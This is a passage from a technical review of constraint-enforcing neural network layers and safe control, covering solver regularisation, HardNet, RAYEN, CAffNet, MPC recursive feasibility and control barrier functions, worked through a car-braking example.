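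The simplest method adds a small number η to each diagonal entry, giving A + ηI, where I is the identity matrix. This works for a square, positive semidefinite matrix because it raises every eigenvalue by η. Other square matrices can have negative eigenvalues, and if one of these equals −η, adding η makes the matrix singular. With η = 10⁻⁸, for example, diag(1, −10⁻⁸) becomes diag(1, 0). The method does not apply when A has more columns than rows, as constraint matrices usually do. In the 50 × 50 test, Wong and colleagues found that η = 10⁻⁸ blocked the attacks. The test loss was 4.86, compared with 4.43 without a defence, a difference well within the variation between runs.

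The shape of A stops mattering if the solver adds the small numbers to its own linear system instead. For a problem with only equality constraints, the KKT conditions give a system with the matrix

[ Q  Aᵀ ; A  0 ]

which is singular whenever the rows of A are linearly dependent. Replacing Q with Q + ρI and the zero block with −ρI, for a small ρ > 0, makes it invertible for every A. If the new matrix sent some vector (x, y) to zero, then (Q + ρI)x + Aᵀy = 0 and Ax = ρy. Multiplying the first equation by xᵀ and substituting the second gives xᵀ(Q + ρI)x + ρ‖y‖² = 0. Neither term can be negative, so x and y must both be zero.

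The solver of Papatheodorou and colleagues penalises the distance from a reference estimate of the solution rather than from zero. If the reference converges to the solution, the penalty vanishes and leaves no error in the equations. The penalty keeps the linear algebra stable without altering the constraint matrix A, but if the equations are inconsistent, the solver still has to relax some of them.

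### Keeping the cost matrix positive semidefinite

The defence controls A, but the solver also uses Q. In a small experiment with a 2 × 2 matrix, Wong and colleagues found an input that produced NaN even though A had a low condition number, because qpth computed an intermediate matrix that was nearly singular. The SVD defence at B = 2 stopped the attack in this experiment. In general, the condition number of AQ⁻¹Aᵀ can be as large as the square of A's condition number multiplied by that of Q, so a designer who wants to limit it has to control both condition numbers.

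In tests by Wong and colleagues, the training loss fluctuated and the model no longer converged when gradient updates made Q stop being positive semidefinite. They note that an attacker could cause this deliberately during training.

The usual remedy is to learn a factor of Q instead of Q itself. In their example code for qpth, Amos and Kolter learn a lower-triangular matrix L and compute Q = LLᵀ + εI, with ε = 10⁻⁴. Then xᵀQx = ‖Lᵀx‖² + ε‖x‖², which is positive for every nonzero x, whatever values L takes during training. The Sudoku layer avoids the difficulty by fixing Q at 0.1 times the identity.

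The factor keeps the smallest eigenvalue of Q at ε or above but does not limit the largest. If the largest eigenvalue grows to 100, the condition number can reach a million. In single precision, ε can also be lost to rounding. For example, adding 10⁻⁴ to a diagonal entry of 10,000 leaves the stored number unchanged. Limiting the size of L's entries prevents both problems.

### Linear solvers that return wrong numbers

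Optimisation solvers rely on general routines for solving linear equations, which can also fail without warning. Wong and colleagues found that lu_solve gave wildly wrong results for singular matrices in PyTorch 1.8.1 and TensorFlow 2.5.0. They expected such a routine to raise an error that the calling program could catch, but there was no agreed fix at the time.

Some PyTorch functions check for singular matrices by default, and others do not. `torch.linalg.solve` raises an error if the matrix is not invertible. If one matrix in a batch is singular, the whole call fails, so one hostile input can prevent every other input in the batch from getting an answer. `torch.linalg.solve_ex` and `torch.linalg.lu_factor_ex` skip the check unless the caller requests it, and return a status code that the calling program must read. Skipping the check means the CPU does not have to wait for the GPU to finish.

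Even the checked function can miss a nearly singular matrix, because it tests for an exact zero during the factorisation and rounding errors often leave a tiny non-zero number instead. PyTorch's documentation warns that its solvers may silently return incorrect results for such matrices. It recommends detecting them by computing the singular values or the condition number, and notes that double precision often helps, but not in every case. If the input contains NaN or infinity, the linear algebra functions may return more non-finite values, raise an error or crash the program. The layer should therefore check that its problem data are finite before any other step, including the SVD.

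The SVD defence depends on these routines too. According to the PyTorch documentation, an SVD may be inaccurate, and its gradients infinite, when two singular values are close to each other. This can happen even in a well-conditioned matrix such as the identity, whose singular values are all equal. In operation, only the accuracy matters, and the program can check it by computing the condition number of A′ before calling the solver. During training, the program also has to check that the gradients are finite before updating the weights.

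## Designing constraints that always have a solution

Raising small singular values keeps the arithmetic stable, but it does not help when the constraints contradict each other. A designer can prevent contradictions by limiting which constraints the network can compute. The most restrictive design has a solution for every input, while more flexible designs guarantee a valid output only under conditions that an unfamiliar input can violate.

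### Constraints built around a known point

The simplest design starts with a point and builds constraints that this point satisfies. For the inequalities Gx ≤ h, the network does not compute h directly. It supplies a point z and a vector w with one entry per constraint, and the program sets

h = Gz + exp(w)

where exp acts on each entry separately. At x = z the constraints become Gz ≤ Gz + exp(w), which is true because exp(w) is always positive. The problem therefore has a solution for every G, z and w. Equalities work the same way, with b = Az. Papers that write the inequalities as Cx ≤ u give the rule as u = Cz + exp(h), where h is then the free vector.

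Amos and Kolter use a construction of this kind. It suits rules that the network has to learn, such as those of Sudoku, because the right-hand sides of the constraints are not fixed in advance. Physical limits have fixed right-hand sides, which the construction may be unable to produce.

In the braking layer, G is (−1, 1, 1). With z = −7, the brake limit of 8 requires exp(w₁) = 1 and the engine limit of 3 requires exp(w₂) = 10. At 20 m/s and a distance of 40 m, the stopping rule a ≤ −5 requires exp(w₃) = 2. At the same speed and 20 m, the rule becomes a ≤ −10, which would require exp(w₃) = −3, and that is impossible. Moving z to −11 allows this rule, but the brake constraint then becomes −a ≤ 11 + exp(w₁), which permits harder braking than the real limit of 8. The construction can represent either the real brake limit or the stopping rule at 20 m, but not both, because no acceleration satisfies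 both.

A designer can still keep the physical limits by choosing z strictly inside them and computing the matching entries of w. The network can then produce only constraints that z satisfies. With z = −7.9, for example, its constraints can never require braking harder than 7.9 m/s².

### A fixed set and a ray from inside it

If the constraints never change, the designer can find an interior point once, before the system runs. *RAYEN* (Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues, 2023) solves a small optimisation problem to find a point x₀ that strictly satisfies every inequality. If no such point exists, the designer finds out at this stage. When there are equalities, the search for x₀ is restricted to the line, plane or higher-dimensional space they define.

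In operation, the network outputs a vector v, which is a proposed step from x₀. The layer keeps the direction of v and shortens it if the step would leave the set. For linear inequalities gⱼᵀx ≤ hⱼ, the output is

x = x₀ + v / max(1, k), where k is the largest value of gⱼᵀv / (hⱼ − gⱼᵀx₀).

Each fraction compares how much of constraint j the step would use up with how much is available at x₀. Take the triangle x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, with x₀ = (1, 1) and v = (3, 1). The full step would end at (4, 2), outside the triangle. It moves away from the first two sides but increases x₁ + x₂ by 4 when only 2 is available, so k = 2. The layer halves the step and returns (2.5, 1.5), which lies on the third side. This result is feasible, but the closest point of the triangle to (4, 2) is (3, 1). Finding that point would take an optimisation solver, whereas the ray needs only a few multiplications.

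The same idea works for quadratic constraints and two other common convex types. Tordesillas and colleagues trained a network to plan smooth paths through six overlapping regions, subject to 1,072 linear and 72 quadratic inequalities. They tested it on inputs similar to the training data and on objective weights outside the training range. No path violated a constraint in either test, and the average objective value was within 2% of the optimum. The layer took about 5 microseconds per path in a batch, compared with about 7 milliseconds for Gurobi. For a network trained with a penalty for violations, the average squared distance from the feasible set rose from 0.03 on the familiar inputs to 6,256 on the unfamiliar weights.

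The guarantee relies on the constraints staying fixed, and this shift changed only the objective. In the braking layer, the guarantee would cover the acceleration limits −8 ≤ a ≤ 3 but not the stopping rule, which changes with d. The layer would always request an acceleration that the car can produce, but that acceleration might not stop the car in time.

Tordesillas and colleagues extend the method to changing constraints by requiring h > 0 in every linear inequality, so that x = 0 is always an interior point. This is the known-point design with z = 0, and it restricts h in the same way. On 1,000 random problems of this kind, the outputs satisfied every constraint and the loss was within 6.1% of the optimum.

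When the proposed step leaves the set, changing its length has no effect on the output. Training then receives no gradient that would shorten the step. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, remove this flat region. They first find the point q that the ray method would return, then move it slightly back towards the interior point:

p = x₀ + r(‖v‖²)(q − x₀)

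The function r increases with the length of v and approaches 1 without reaching it. One choice is r(s) = (1 + s)/(2 + s). With this choice, v = (3, 1) in the triangle gives about (2.38, 1.46), and doubling v gives about (2.46, 1.49), so a longer step now changes the output.

The drawback is that a soft-radial layer's output never quite reaches the boundary of the fixed set. If that set is the brake and engine limits, the layer could come close to full braking at −8 but, apart from rounding, never request it. Schneider and Kuhn show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to 1 − r, so it shrinks as the network's outputs grow. But limits on the size of the network's outputs, such as weight decay, maintain a gap between the layer's output and the boundary.

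### Closed-form corrections for changing constraints

The stopping rule needs a method that allows the constraints to depend on the input. In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) write them as l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where A, l and u can all change. If f is the network's raw output, the layer returns

y = f + A⁺[max(0, l − Af) − max(0, Af − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying the formula by A gives Af with each entry below its lower bound raised to that bound, each entry above its upper bound lowered to that bound, and the others unchanged.

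The guarantee requires that the constraints have a solution for the given input and that the rows of A are linearly independent. Independence limits the number of rows to the number of outputs. It also makes it easy to check whether a solution exists. If the rows are independent, Ay can take any value, so the constraints contradict each other only when a lower bound exceeds its upper bound.

The braking layer has one output, so the designer has to merge its constraints into a single row:

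−8 ≤ a ≤ min(3, −v²/(2d))

At 20 m/s and 40 m, the bounds are −8 and −5, and the layer corrects a raw output of −2 to −5. At 20 m, the upper bound is −10, which is below the lower bound. The formula still returns a number:

| Raw output | Returned at d = 20 m | Brake limit a ≥ −8 | Stopping rule a ≤ −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −10 | Violated | Satisfied |
| −9 | −9 | Violated | Violated |
| −12 | −8 | Satisfied | Violated |

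Nothing in the formula signals that the bounds have crossed, so the program has to compare them first.

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a simulated vehicle steering around two elliptical obstacles, each with its own control barrier function. HardNet never violated the constraints, and its average cost was 519, compared with 948 for a QP that stayed as close as possible to a simple controller. The vehicle has two controls, so at most two constraints can be linearly independent. The obstacles already account for both, so adding separate limits on speed and turning would break the independence condition.

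Nearly dependent rows are also a problem because they make the condition number κ of A large. In the proof that HardNet can still approximate any suitable function, the correction can multiply the network's error by up to 1 + 2κ, which is 201 when κ = 100.

If the rows are fully dependent, AAᵀ has no inverse. A pseudoinverse still gives an answer, but it may be wrong. Suppose the braking layer keeps −8 ≤ a ≤ 3 and a ≤ −5 as separate rows. The pseudoinverse averages the corrections from the two rows, so a raw output of −2 moves only halfway to −5 and ends at −3.5.

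Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove the limit on the number of constraints. Their layer handles any number of linear inequalities Ay ≤ b, including redundant ones, as follows:

1. If the raw output f satisfies every constraint, return it.
2. Otherwise, take every combination of constraints, up to as many at a time as there are outputs. For each combination, move f to the nearest point where those constraints hold with equality.
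3. If this leaves some freedom of movement, shift the point along the boundary by an amount that a second network has learned.
4. Discard every candidate that violates any of the original constraints.
5. Return the remaining candidate closest to f.

If the constraints have a solution, at least one candidate satisfies all of them. In two dimensions, for example, two constraints that hold with equality determine each corner of a feasible polygon. The layer tries every pair, so it finds every corner. In the braking layer at 40 m, the candidates are −8, 3 and −5. Of these, −8 and −5 satisfy every constraint, and −5 is closer to a raw output of −2.

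At 20 m, the candidates are −8, 3 and −10, and none of them satisfies all three constraints, so the list of feasible candidates is empty. In exact arithmetic, an empty list proves that the problem is infeasible. This is an advantage over HardNet's formula if the program checks for an empty list before looking for the closest candidate.

The number of combinations can reach 2ᵐ − 1 for m constraints. One test by Zhao and colleagues had five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. Writing each equality as two inequalities gives 11 constraints and 1,023 combinations. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 problems, against 26 seconds for the general solver IPOPT and 2 milliseconds for HardNet. Using fewer combinations almost halved CAffNet's time. With 20 constraints and 10 outputs, the full method would need 616,665 combinations.

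CAffNet violated no constraints in any of its tests. In the solver test, HardNet violated nearly all the equalities, but its guarantee did not apply because there were more constraints than outputs. In a simulated driving task with three obstacles, HardNet violated 2.6% of the constraints and CAffNet none, although CAffNet's average cost was about twice as high. CAffNet also had to be trained with the correction in place. When Zhao and colleagues added the correction only after training, a robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. CAffNet's output can also jump when two candidates are equally close, which could matter for machines that need smooth commands.

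### Corrections that repeat until they reach a limit

When the constraints are more general or numerous, the layer usually makes many small corrections. The guarantee then depends on how many corrections it can make in the time available.

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) searches for the feasible point closest to the raw output. Its layer rescales the equations and adds variables to separate the equalities from simple upper and lower bounds. It then alternates between the two groups, since each is easy to satisfy alone. The iterations converge to the closest feasible point if some point satisfies the constraints strictly. But the layer stops after a fixed number of iterations, 100 by default, and returns a point that satisfies the equalities but may violate some inequalities.

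Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extend HardNet to nonlinear constraints, including non-convex ones. At each step, the layer replaces the constraints with linear approximations at the current point and applies a damped version of HardNet's correction:

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r(yₖ)

Here J contains the slopes of the constraints, r contains the current violations, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. If a feasible point exists and the constraints meet further conditions, the violation shrinks towards zero.

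In tests on a vehicle planning ten steps ahead around an obstacle, the layer's average violation of the equations of motion after 500 iterations was 0.0013, and the largest was 0.058. All 100 test cases started from positions known to have a feasible plan. If the constraints contradict each other, the same iteration can converge to a compromise between them. In the braking layer at 20 m, it would approach −9 m/s², which violates both the brake limit and the stopping rule by 1 m/s².

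Kaczmarz-type methods correct one violated constraint, or a small group of them, at a time. *Convex-SKM-Net* (Zhu, Zhang and Hou, 2026) first satisfies the equalities, then approximates each curved constraint by a flat boundary and corrects the most violated group. When the constraints have a solution, each correction brings the point closer to the feasible set, because every feasible point also satisfies the approximate constraints.

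When the constraints have no solution, the corrections may never settle. In the braking layer at 20 m, suppose the method corrects only the most violated constraint each time. From −2 it moves to −10 to satisfy the stopping rule, then to −8 to satisfy the brake limit, and keeps alternating between the two. It returns −8 if it is limited to an even number of corrections and −10 if the limit is odd.

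Problems that are only just feasible can also be slow to solve. The convergence rate that Zhu and colleagues prove depends on σ, the margin by which some point satisfies every inequality. Halving σ can quadruple the number of iterations in their bound. A solver with a fixed iteration limit is therefore most likely to reach it on problems that are close to infeasible.

In tests on control problems for a simulated quadrotor, all 3,000 of the layer's outputs satisfied the constraints to within 0.001, and the layer took between 0.9 and 3.1 milliseconds per problem. Of the iteration counts tried for Πnet, 400 was the smallest that met the same tolerance on every problem, and it took between 76 and 304 milliseconds. With fewer iterations, Πnet's average objective value could look close to optimal while some outputs still violated constraints. MOSEK, a conventional solver, solved the problems exactly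 in 5 to 20 milliseconds on a single processor thread, so the layer's speed advantage over MOSEK was much smaller than its advantage over Πnet.

Whether a tolerance matters depends on the units. In the braking layer at 40 m, an error of 0.001 m/s² makes the car overshoot by 8 mm. The designer can allow for this by tightening the stopping rule by 0.001 m/s², but at 25 m this margin leaves no solution.

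### What the guarantees assume

The table compares the designs. The times come from different tasks and computers, so they indicate only rough scale.

| Design | Constraints covered | Assumes a non-empty set for every input? | Exact or approximate | Cost | Reported violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known point | Linear, with a restricted right-hand side | No; z is always feasible | Exact feasibility; a solver still finds the optimum | One QP | None by construction |
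| RAYEN | Fixed convex sets of four common types | No; the designer checks once | Exact | About 5 µs per path | 0 |
| Soft-radial projection | Fixed convex sets | No; the designer checks once | Exact, but never on the boundary | A formula or a one-dimensional search | None by construction |
| HardNet | Changing linear constraints with independent rows | Yes | Exact | One small linear system | 0 when its conditions held |
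| CAffNet | Any number of changing linear constraints | Yes | Exact | Up to 2ᵐ − 1 candidates | 0 |
| Πnet | Changing convex constraints | Yes, with a strictly feasible point for convergence | Equalities exact, inequalities approximate | 76–304 ms at 400 iterations | Up to 1.5% of outputs exceeded 0.001 on power-grid problems |
| HardNet++ | Changing nonlinear constraints | Yes, with further conditions | Approximate | 500 iterations in its test | Up to 0.058 |
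| Convex-SKM-Net | Changing convex constraints | Yes | Inequalities approximate | 0.9–3.1 ms on quadrotor problems | None above 0.001 |

For the last five designs, "guaranteed feasible" means "feasible if this input's constraints have a solution". *DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) makes the same assumption for a car's path planner with 200 nonlinear constraints, and its layer also stops at a tolerance or an iteration limit. The papers state this assumption openly, but it is easy to miss in an abstract that promises constraint satisfaction for all inputs. Zhao and colleagues add in their impact statement that the guarantee covers only the specified constraints, which may be incomplete.

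Zero violations in a test are not evidence that every problem in operation will have a solution, because such a test contained only problems that had one. Researchers often design the test to ensure this. In the solver tests for HardNet and CAffNet, the input x sets the equalities Cy = x, and the fixed inequalities are Gy ≤ h. Every entry of x lies between −1 and 1, and the researchers chose h large enough that a known point satisfies the inequalities for every such x.

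An input outside the range can leave the constraints with no solution. In one dimension with C = G = 1, the same method gives y = x and y ≤ 1. Every x from −1 to 1 has a solution, but x = 1.5 requires y to be both 1.5 and at most 1. Training only on the original range would never produce this contradiction.

A designer using one of these five layers therefore has to establish the missing condition separately. For the braking layer, the condition is d ≥ v²/16 when d is positive. In a control system, the condition also has to hold for every later problem, even though the current action changes those problems.

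### Reporting the shortfall

The designer can remove the condition from the braking layer by clamping the stopping rule at the brake limit:

a ≤ max(−8, −v²/(2d))

With the clamped rule, a = −8 satisfies every constraint for any positive distance estimate. But at 20 m/s with an estimated distance of 20 m, the original rule requires braking at 10 m/s² and the clamped rule requires only 8. The solver returns −8 and reports success without showing the 2 m/s² shortfall, although the car will hit the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s if the estimate is correct.

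Braking fully is still the best this layer can do at 20 m. But the layer also returns −8 at 25 m, where the car just stops in time, and at 10 m, where it hits the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s, so the rest of the system cannot distinguish these cases from the action alone. Steering away or warning the passengers might help at 10 m, but the action doesn't indicate that either is needed. The clamp also affects training, because below 25 m the output no longer changes with d and the gradient is zero.

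The program should therefore calculate the shortfall from the original rule, before clamping it:

shortfall = max(0, v²/(2d) − 8)

This gives 0 at 25 m, 2 m/s² at 20 m and 12 m/s² at 10 m. In general, the layer should return four things along with its action:

- **The largest violation of each original constraint**, in physical units. A single total could add metres to metres per second squared and hide which limit the action breaks.
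- **Any constraint that the program changed**, with its value before and after the change. At 20 m, this would show that the stopping rule went from −10 to −8.
- **Whether the correction finished**, with the tolerance and the number of iterations. Convex-SKM-Net already returns its largest remaining violation and a success flag. If it received the clamped rule, however, it would report success at 20 m.
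- **The distance between the raw output and the corrected one.** A large correction can mean that the network is proposing actions far outside the limits, even if the final action satisfies them.

The shortfall cannot be used to detect errors in the distance estimate. For example, if the network estimates that an obstacle is 40 m away when it is 20 m away, the reported shortfall is zero.

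## Keeping each successive problem solvable in control

A control layer solves a new problem many times a second, and each action changes the state from which the next problem starts. An action that solves one problem can therefore make a later one unsolvable. Suppose the braking layer had a weaker rule that only forbade the car from passing the obstacle within the next second. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the obstacle is 40 m away, a = 0 satisfies this rule. One second later the car is 20 m away, and full braking takes 25 m, so a collision is certain. The layer still finds a solution, because a = 0 brings the car exactly to the obstacle by the end of the next second. Only the third problem, which starts at the obstacle, has no solution within the brake limit, and by then more than a second has passed since the car could last have stopped in time.

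The stopping rule avoids this because it looks all the way to standstill. Suppose the layer holds an acceleration a while the car travels s metres. The new speed satisfies v₁² = v² + 2as, and the new distance is d₁ = d − s. Since the rule requires a ≤ −v²/(2d),

v₁² ≤ v² − v²s/d = v²(d − s)/d, and so v₁²/(2d₁) ≤ v²/(2d).

The braking that the rule requires never increases. At 20 m/s with 40 m left, the layer brakes at 5 m/s². One second later the car is travelling at 15 m/s with 22.5 m left, and the required braking is still 5 m/s². The car can stop from any state with v² ≤ 16d. If it starts in one of these states and the controller follows the rule, it stays within them and every successive problem is feasible, provided the controller's estimates are right and the brakes deliver the commanded deceleration.

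A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted control keeps the system in the set. The set v² ≤ 16d is control invariant because full braking keeps the car in it. The larger set d ≥ 0, which contains every state before a collision, is not, because no permitted acceleration can keep a car in it when the car is travelling at 20 m/s with d = 20 m.

### The shifted-plan proof

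Model predictive control (MPC) is recursively feasible if applying the first action of each plan ensures that the next problem also has a solution. Looking ahead does not guarantee this, because a danger can lie just beyond the planning horizon. As Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, the guarantee also needs terminal conditions, invariant sets or robustness margins.

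The standard proof uses a terminal set and a terminal controller. Let z be the state, which for the car is the pair (d, v), and let f(z, u) be the state one step after applying control u. From the current state z₀, the layer chooses controls u₀, …, u_N₋₁ such that:

- each next state is zᵢ₊₁ = f(zᵢ, uᵢ);
- every control is within the actuator limits, and every state satisfies the safety constraints;
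- the last state, z_N, lies in the terminal set.

The designer chooses the terminal set so that all its states are safe, and supplies a terminal controller κ that keeps the system in the set without exceeding the actuator limits.

Now suppose the layer has found a plan and applied u₀. If the model is correct, the system is at z₁. Drop the first control from the old plan and append the terminal controller's action:

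u₁, u₂, …, u_N₋₁, κ(z_N).

The old plan satisfied the constraints at z₁, …, z_N. The appended control is within the limits and leads from z_N to another state in the terminal set, so the shifted plan is feasible for the new problem. The same argument applies at every later step. The solver does not have to use the shifted plan, and the proof does not require the old plan to have been optimal.

The car example uses one-second steps, a three-step horizon and "stopped at or before the obstacle" as the terminal set. The terminal controller is a = 0. If the car starts at 20 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle, one feasible plan brakes at 8, 8 and 4 m/s² and stops after 26 m. After the first second, the car is travelling at 12 m/s, 24 m from the obstacle. The shifted plan brakes at 8, 4 and 0 m/s² and stops at the same place.

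A small terminal set makes this proof easy but excludes safe states. With a two-step horizon, the car can lose at most 16 m/s, so at 20 m/s the problem has no solution even if the obstacle is a kilometre away. The designer can lengthen the horizon or use the larger terminal set v² ≤ 16d, with full braking until standstill as its controller. The problem is still convex with that set, but it is no longer a QP because the set has a curved boundary.

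### Which premise an unfamiliar input breaks

The proof requires that the first problem has a solution and that the constraints do not tighten unexpectedly from one step to the next. It also relies on three assumptions about the system.

The model must predict the next state correctly. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the obstacle is 30 m away and the layer commands the 6.67 m/s² of braking needed to stop in time. On a wet road, the brakes deliver only 5 m/s². One second later the car is travelling at 15 m/s with 12.5 m left. Stopping now takes 9 m/s², which exceeds the limit of 8 m/s², so the next problem has no solution.

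The state estimate must also be correct, and in the braking layer this assumption fails when the image is unfamiliar. In the earlier example, where the network estimates 40 m to an obstacle 30 m away, the car brakes too gently and reaches the same hopeless state on a dry road. The solver reports infeasibility only if the network then corrects its estimate. If the network also predicts friction or constraints, an unfamiliar input can make the model inaccurate or tighten the constraints.

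Finally, any disturbance must stay within a known bound, and the designer must tighten the constraints enough for the shifted plan to remain feasible despite it. Subtracting the largest error from each estimate may not be enough. Suppose every distance estimate is within 10 m of the true value, and the layer subtracts 10 m. At 20 m/s and a true distance of 40 m, a correct estimate leaves 30 m after the subtraction, and the layer brakes at 6.67 m/s². One second later the true distance is 23.3 m, but the new estimate may be as low as 13.3 m. Subtracting 10 m again leaves 3.3 m, and the problem has no solution.

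The program can avoid this by storing the previous cautious distance. Subtracting the distance travelled gives 13.3 m, which is still a valid lower limit for a stationary obstacle. Taking the larger of the old and new limits keeps the problem feasible. But the error bound has to hold for every estimate, because if an unfamiliar image once produces a wrong estimate of 100 m, the resulting limit persists and overrides the correct estimates that follow.

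### When a barrier constraint conflicts with the brakes

Control barrier functions (CBFs) do without the long plan. Let h(z) be such a function, positive at safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set, and write ḣ for its rate of change, which depends on the control u. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, give the usual constraint as

ḣ(z, u) ≥ −α(h(z)),

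where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge, but more slowly the closer it gets. With α(h) = γh, for example, h never falls below h(0)e^(−γt). A QP then finds the control closest to the one that an ordinary controller requests. For systems whose motion depends linearly on the control, the constraint is linear too.

The function h is a CBF only if some control within the actuator limits satisfies the constraint at every safe state. A measure of distance often fails this test. For the car, h = d gives ḣ = −v, which does not contain the acceleration at all. High-order CBFs get around this by differentiating again. Define ψ = pd − v for a positive number p, and require ψ to fall no faster than pψ. This gives

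a ≤ p²d − 2pv.

The table shows a car travelling at 20 m/s with 30 m left to stop, which it can do by braking at 6.67 m/s². The layer chooses the gentlest acceleration that satisfies the constraint.

| p | Constraint at the start | When it contradicts the brake limit | Can the car still stop then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≤ −10 | Immediately | Yes |
| 1.2 | a ≤ −4.8 | After about 0.27 s | Yes |
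| 2 | a ≤ 40 | After about 0.63 s | No |

With p = 1, the constraint requires too much braking too early. With p = 2, the car coasts until it is 20 m away, by which point it can no longer stop in time.

A function that includes the brake limit removes the conflict. For h = 16d − v², the rate is ḣ = −2v(8 + a). Full braking (a = −8) makes this rate zero, which satisfies the constraint whenever h ≥ 0, so the QP has a solution at every such state. But most machines have no such convenient formula, and checking a candidate function at every state is hard when the system has many variables.

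### Learning how strict the barrier should be

BarrierNet places a CBF-based QP at the end of a neural network and learns settings such as p. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* that the original version learned from example controls that already satisfied the safety constraints and actuator limits. Such examples can be hard to obtain for complex tasks.

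Their December 2025 extension generates its own reference controls. One network sets the initial barrier settings, another produces the QP's objective, and a third adjusts the settings as the state changes. The QP is differentiable, so training can backpropagate through a whole simulated trajectory.

Liu and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for feasibility. With separate settings p₁ and p₂, the car's constraint becomes

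a ≤ p₂ψ − p₁v, where ψ = p₁d − v.

If ψ is positive, raising p₂ loosens the constraint, and a large enough p₂ makes it compatible with the brake limit. The general theorem extends this result to the last step of any high-order CBF.

The theorem assumes that ψ remains positive at all later times, which is the difficult part. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s with 20.5 m left to stop. With p₁ = 1, ψ is 0.5, and p₂ = 24 gives a ≤ −8. The QP has a solution, but the car needs 25 m to stop, and even under full braking ψ reaches zero about 0.04 seconds later. Liu and colleagues include the condition that ψ remains positive in the training objective, but state that their method does not strictly guarantee it.

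The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to visit two regions in order while avoiding two obstacles. Each controller was scored by robustness, a number that is positive when the robot meets all its requirements. The best scores were about 0.45 with fixed settings, 0.6 with changing settings and 0.7 when training also rewarded feasibility. Without that reward, the robot exceeded its control limits at some points in training.

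After a warm start, however, the optimisation treated the controls as unconstrained, and the control limits appeared only in the training objective. The trained robot stayed within these limits in the plotted runs, but the experiment did not test whether a QP with hard limits would always have had a solution. Several runs with fixed settings also passed through an obstacle. The QP updates the controls only every 0.1 seconds, and its continuous-time guarantee does not cover the time between updates.

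### Simulating a backup controller

Backup CBFs avoid the search for a formula such as 16d − v². The designer supplies a controller that is known to work in a small set of states, and the program finds the larger safe set by simulation:

1. Choose a backup controller and a small backup set in which it keeps the system safe indefinitely.
2. From the current state, simulate the backup controller for T seconds.
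3. Admit the state only if the simulated path stays safe throughout and ends in the backup set.
4. Choose a control that keeps the system among the admitted states.

The admitted states form a control-invariant set because, if the system follows the backup controller for a moment, the rest of the simulated path is still safe and reaches the backup set, where the controller can continue indefinitely. This is the shifted-plan argument again, with the backup set as the terminal set.

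In the car example, the backup controller brakes at 8 m/s² until the car stops, and the backup set contains the stationary states with d ≥ 0. From speed v, the simulated car stops after v²/16 metres, so the test recovers the condition v² ≤ 16d without the designer having to derive it. The simulation must be long enough for the car to stop. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds, so a test that simulates only two seconds would reject that speed at any distance.

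The QP requires the current control to preserve the safety margin at each point on the simulated path and at its end. van Wijk and colleagues show that, for suitable choices of α, the backup controller's action satisfies all these constraints at every admitted state, so the QP always has a solution, even with actuator limits. In practice, the QP checks only a finite number of points on the path, so it needs a fine grid or an extra margin to cover the gaps between them.

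It also has to calculate how the path would change with the starting state. For a system with n state variables, this means solving n + n² differential equations at each control step, or 156 equations for n = 12. To reduce the work, van Wijk and colleagues mix the requested control with the backup control:

u = (1 − μ)u_requested + μu_backup, with 0 ≤ μ ≤ 1.

The controller uses the smallest μ that satisfies the constraints. If the car's ordinary controller requests 3 m/s² and the constraints allow at most −2 m/s², μ is 5/11. Each constraint is linear in μ, and μ = 1 satisfies them all at an admitted state, so a formula can give the smallest μ without a QP solver. The mixture stays within the actuator limits if both controls do and the set of permitted controls is convex. In a simulated braking task, the method matched the full backup QP, while an earlier method with a hand-tuned μ oscillated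 at the edge of the safe set.

### When the backup simulation is wrong

A backup simulation is only as reliable as its model. If the designer knows only that the brakes can decelerate the car at between 5 and 8 m/s², the simulation has to assume 5. It then admits only states with v² ≤ 10d, so a car at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop instead of the 25 m it would need at 8 m/s².

Daş and colleagues reduce this caution as estimates of the system's unknown parameters improve. An estimator supplies a value for each parameter and a proven limit on its error. The program simulates the backup path with these values, calculates how far the true path could differ, and tightens the constraints accordingly. The tightening shrinks as the error limits shrink, but with a general bound on the path error, the tightening can grow exponentially with the length of the simulation.

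The proof shows that any sufficiently smooth controller satisfying the tightened constraints keeps the system safe, but not that such a controller always exists. The backup controller keeps the system in the original safe set but not necessarily in the smaller, tightened set, so the QP can still become infeasible. The system can then switch to the backup controller, which must work for every parameter value in the assumed range.

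In a simulation, a quadrotor about 59% heavier than in its model had to approach a surface. The ordinary backup CBF intervened too late and the quadrotor fell below the minimum height, while the adaptive version kept it safe. This example tests errors in physical parameters such as mass and damping. A wrong distance estimate from an unfamiliar image would be an error in the state, which the method assumes can be measured.

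An oversimplified model causes a related failure. In *FastBridge*, Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2026) study quadrotor safety filters that assume the aircraft achieves any requested acceleration instantly. They prove that the true rate of change of h differs from the predicted rate by the acceleration error multiplied by the sensitivity of h to velocity. For the car, whose margin is h = 16d − v², this sensitivity is −2v. If the brakes deliver 1 m/s² less than requested, ḣ is 40 lower than predicted at 20 m/s and 20 lower at 10 m/s.

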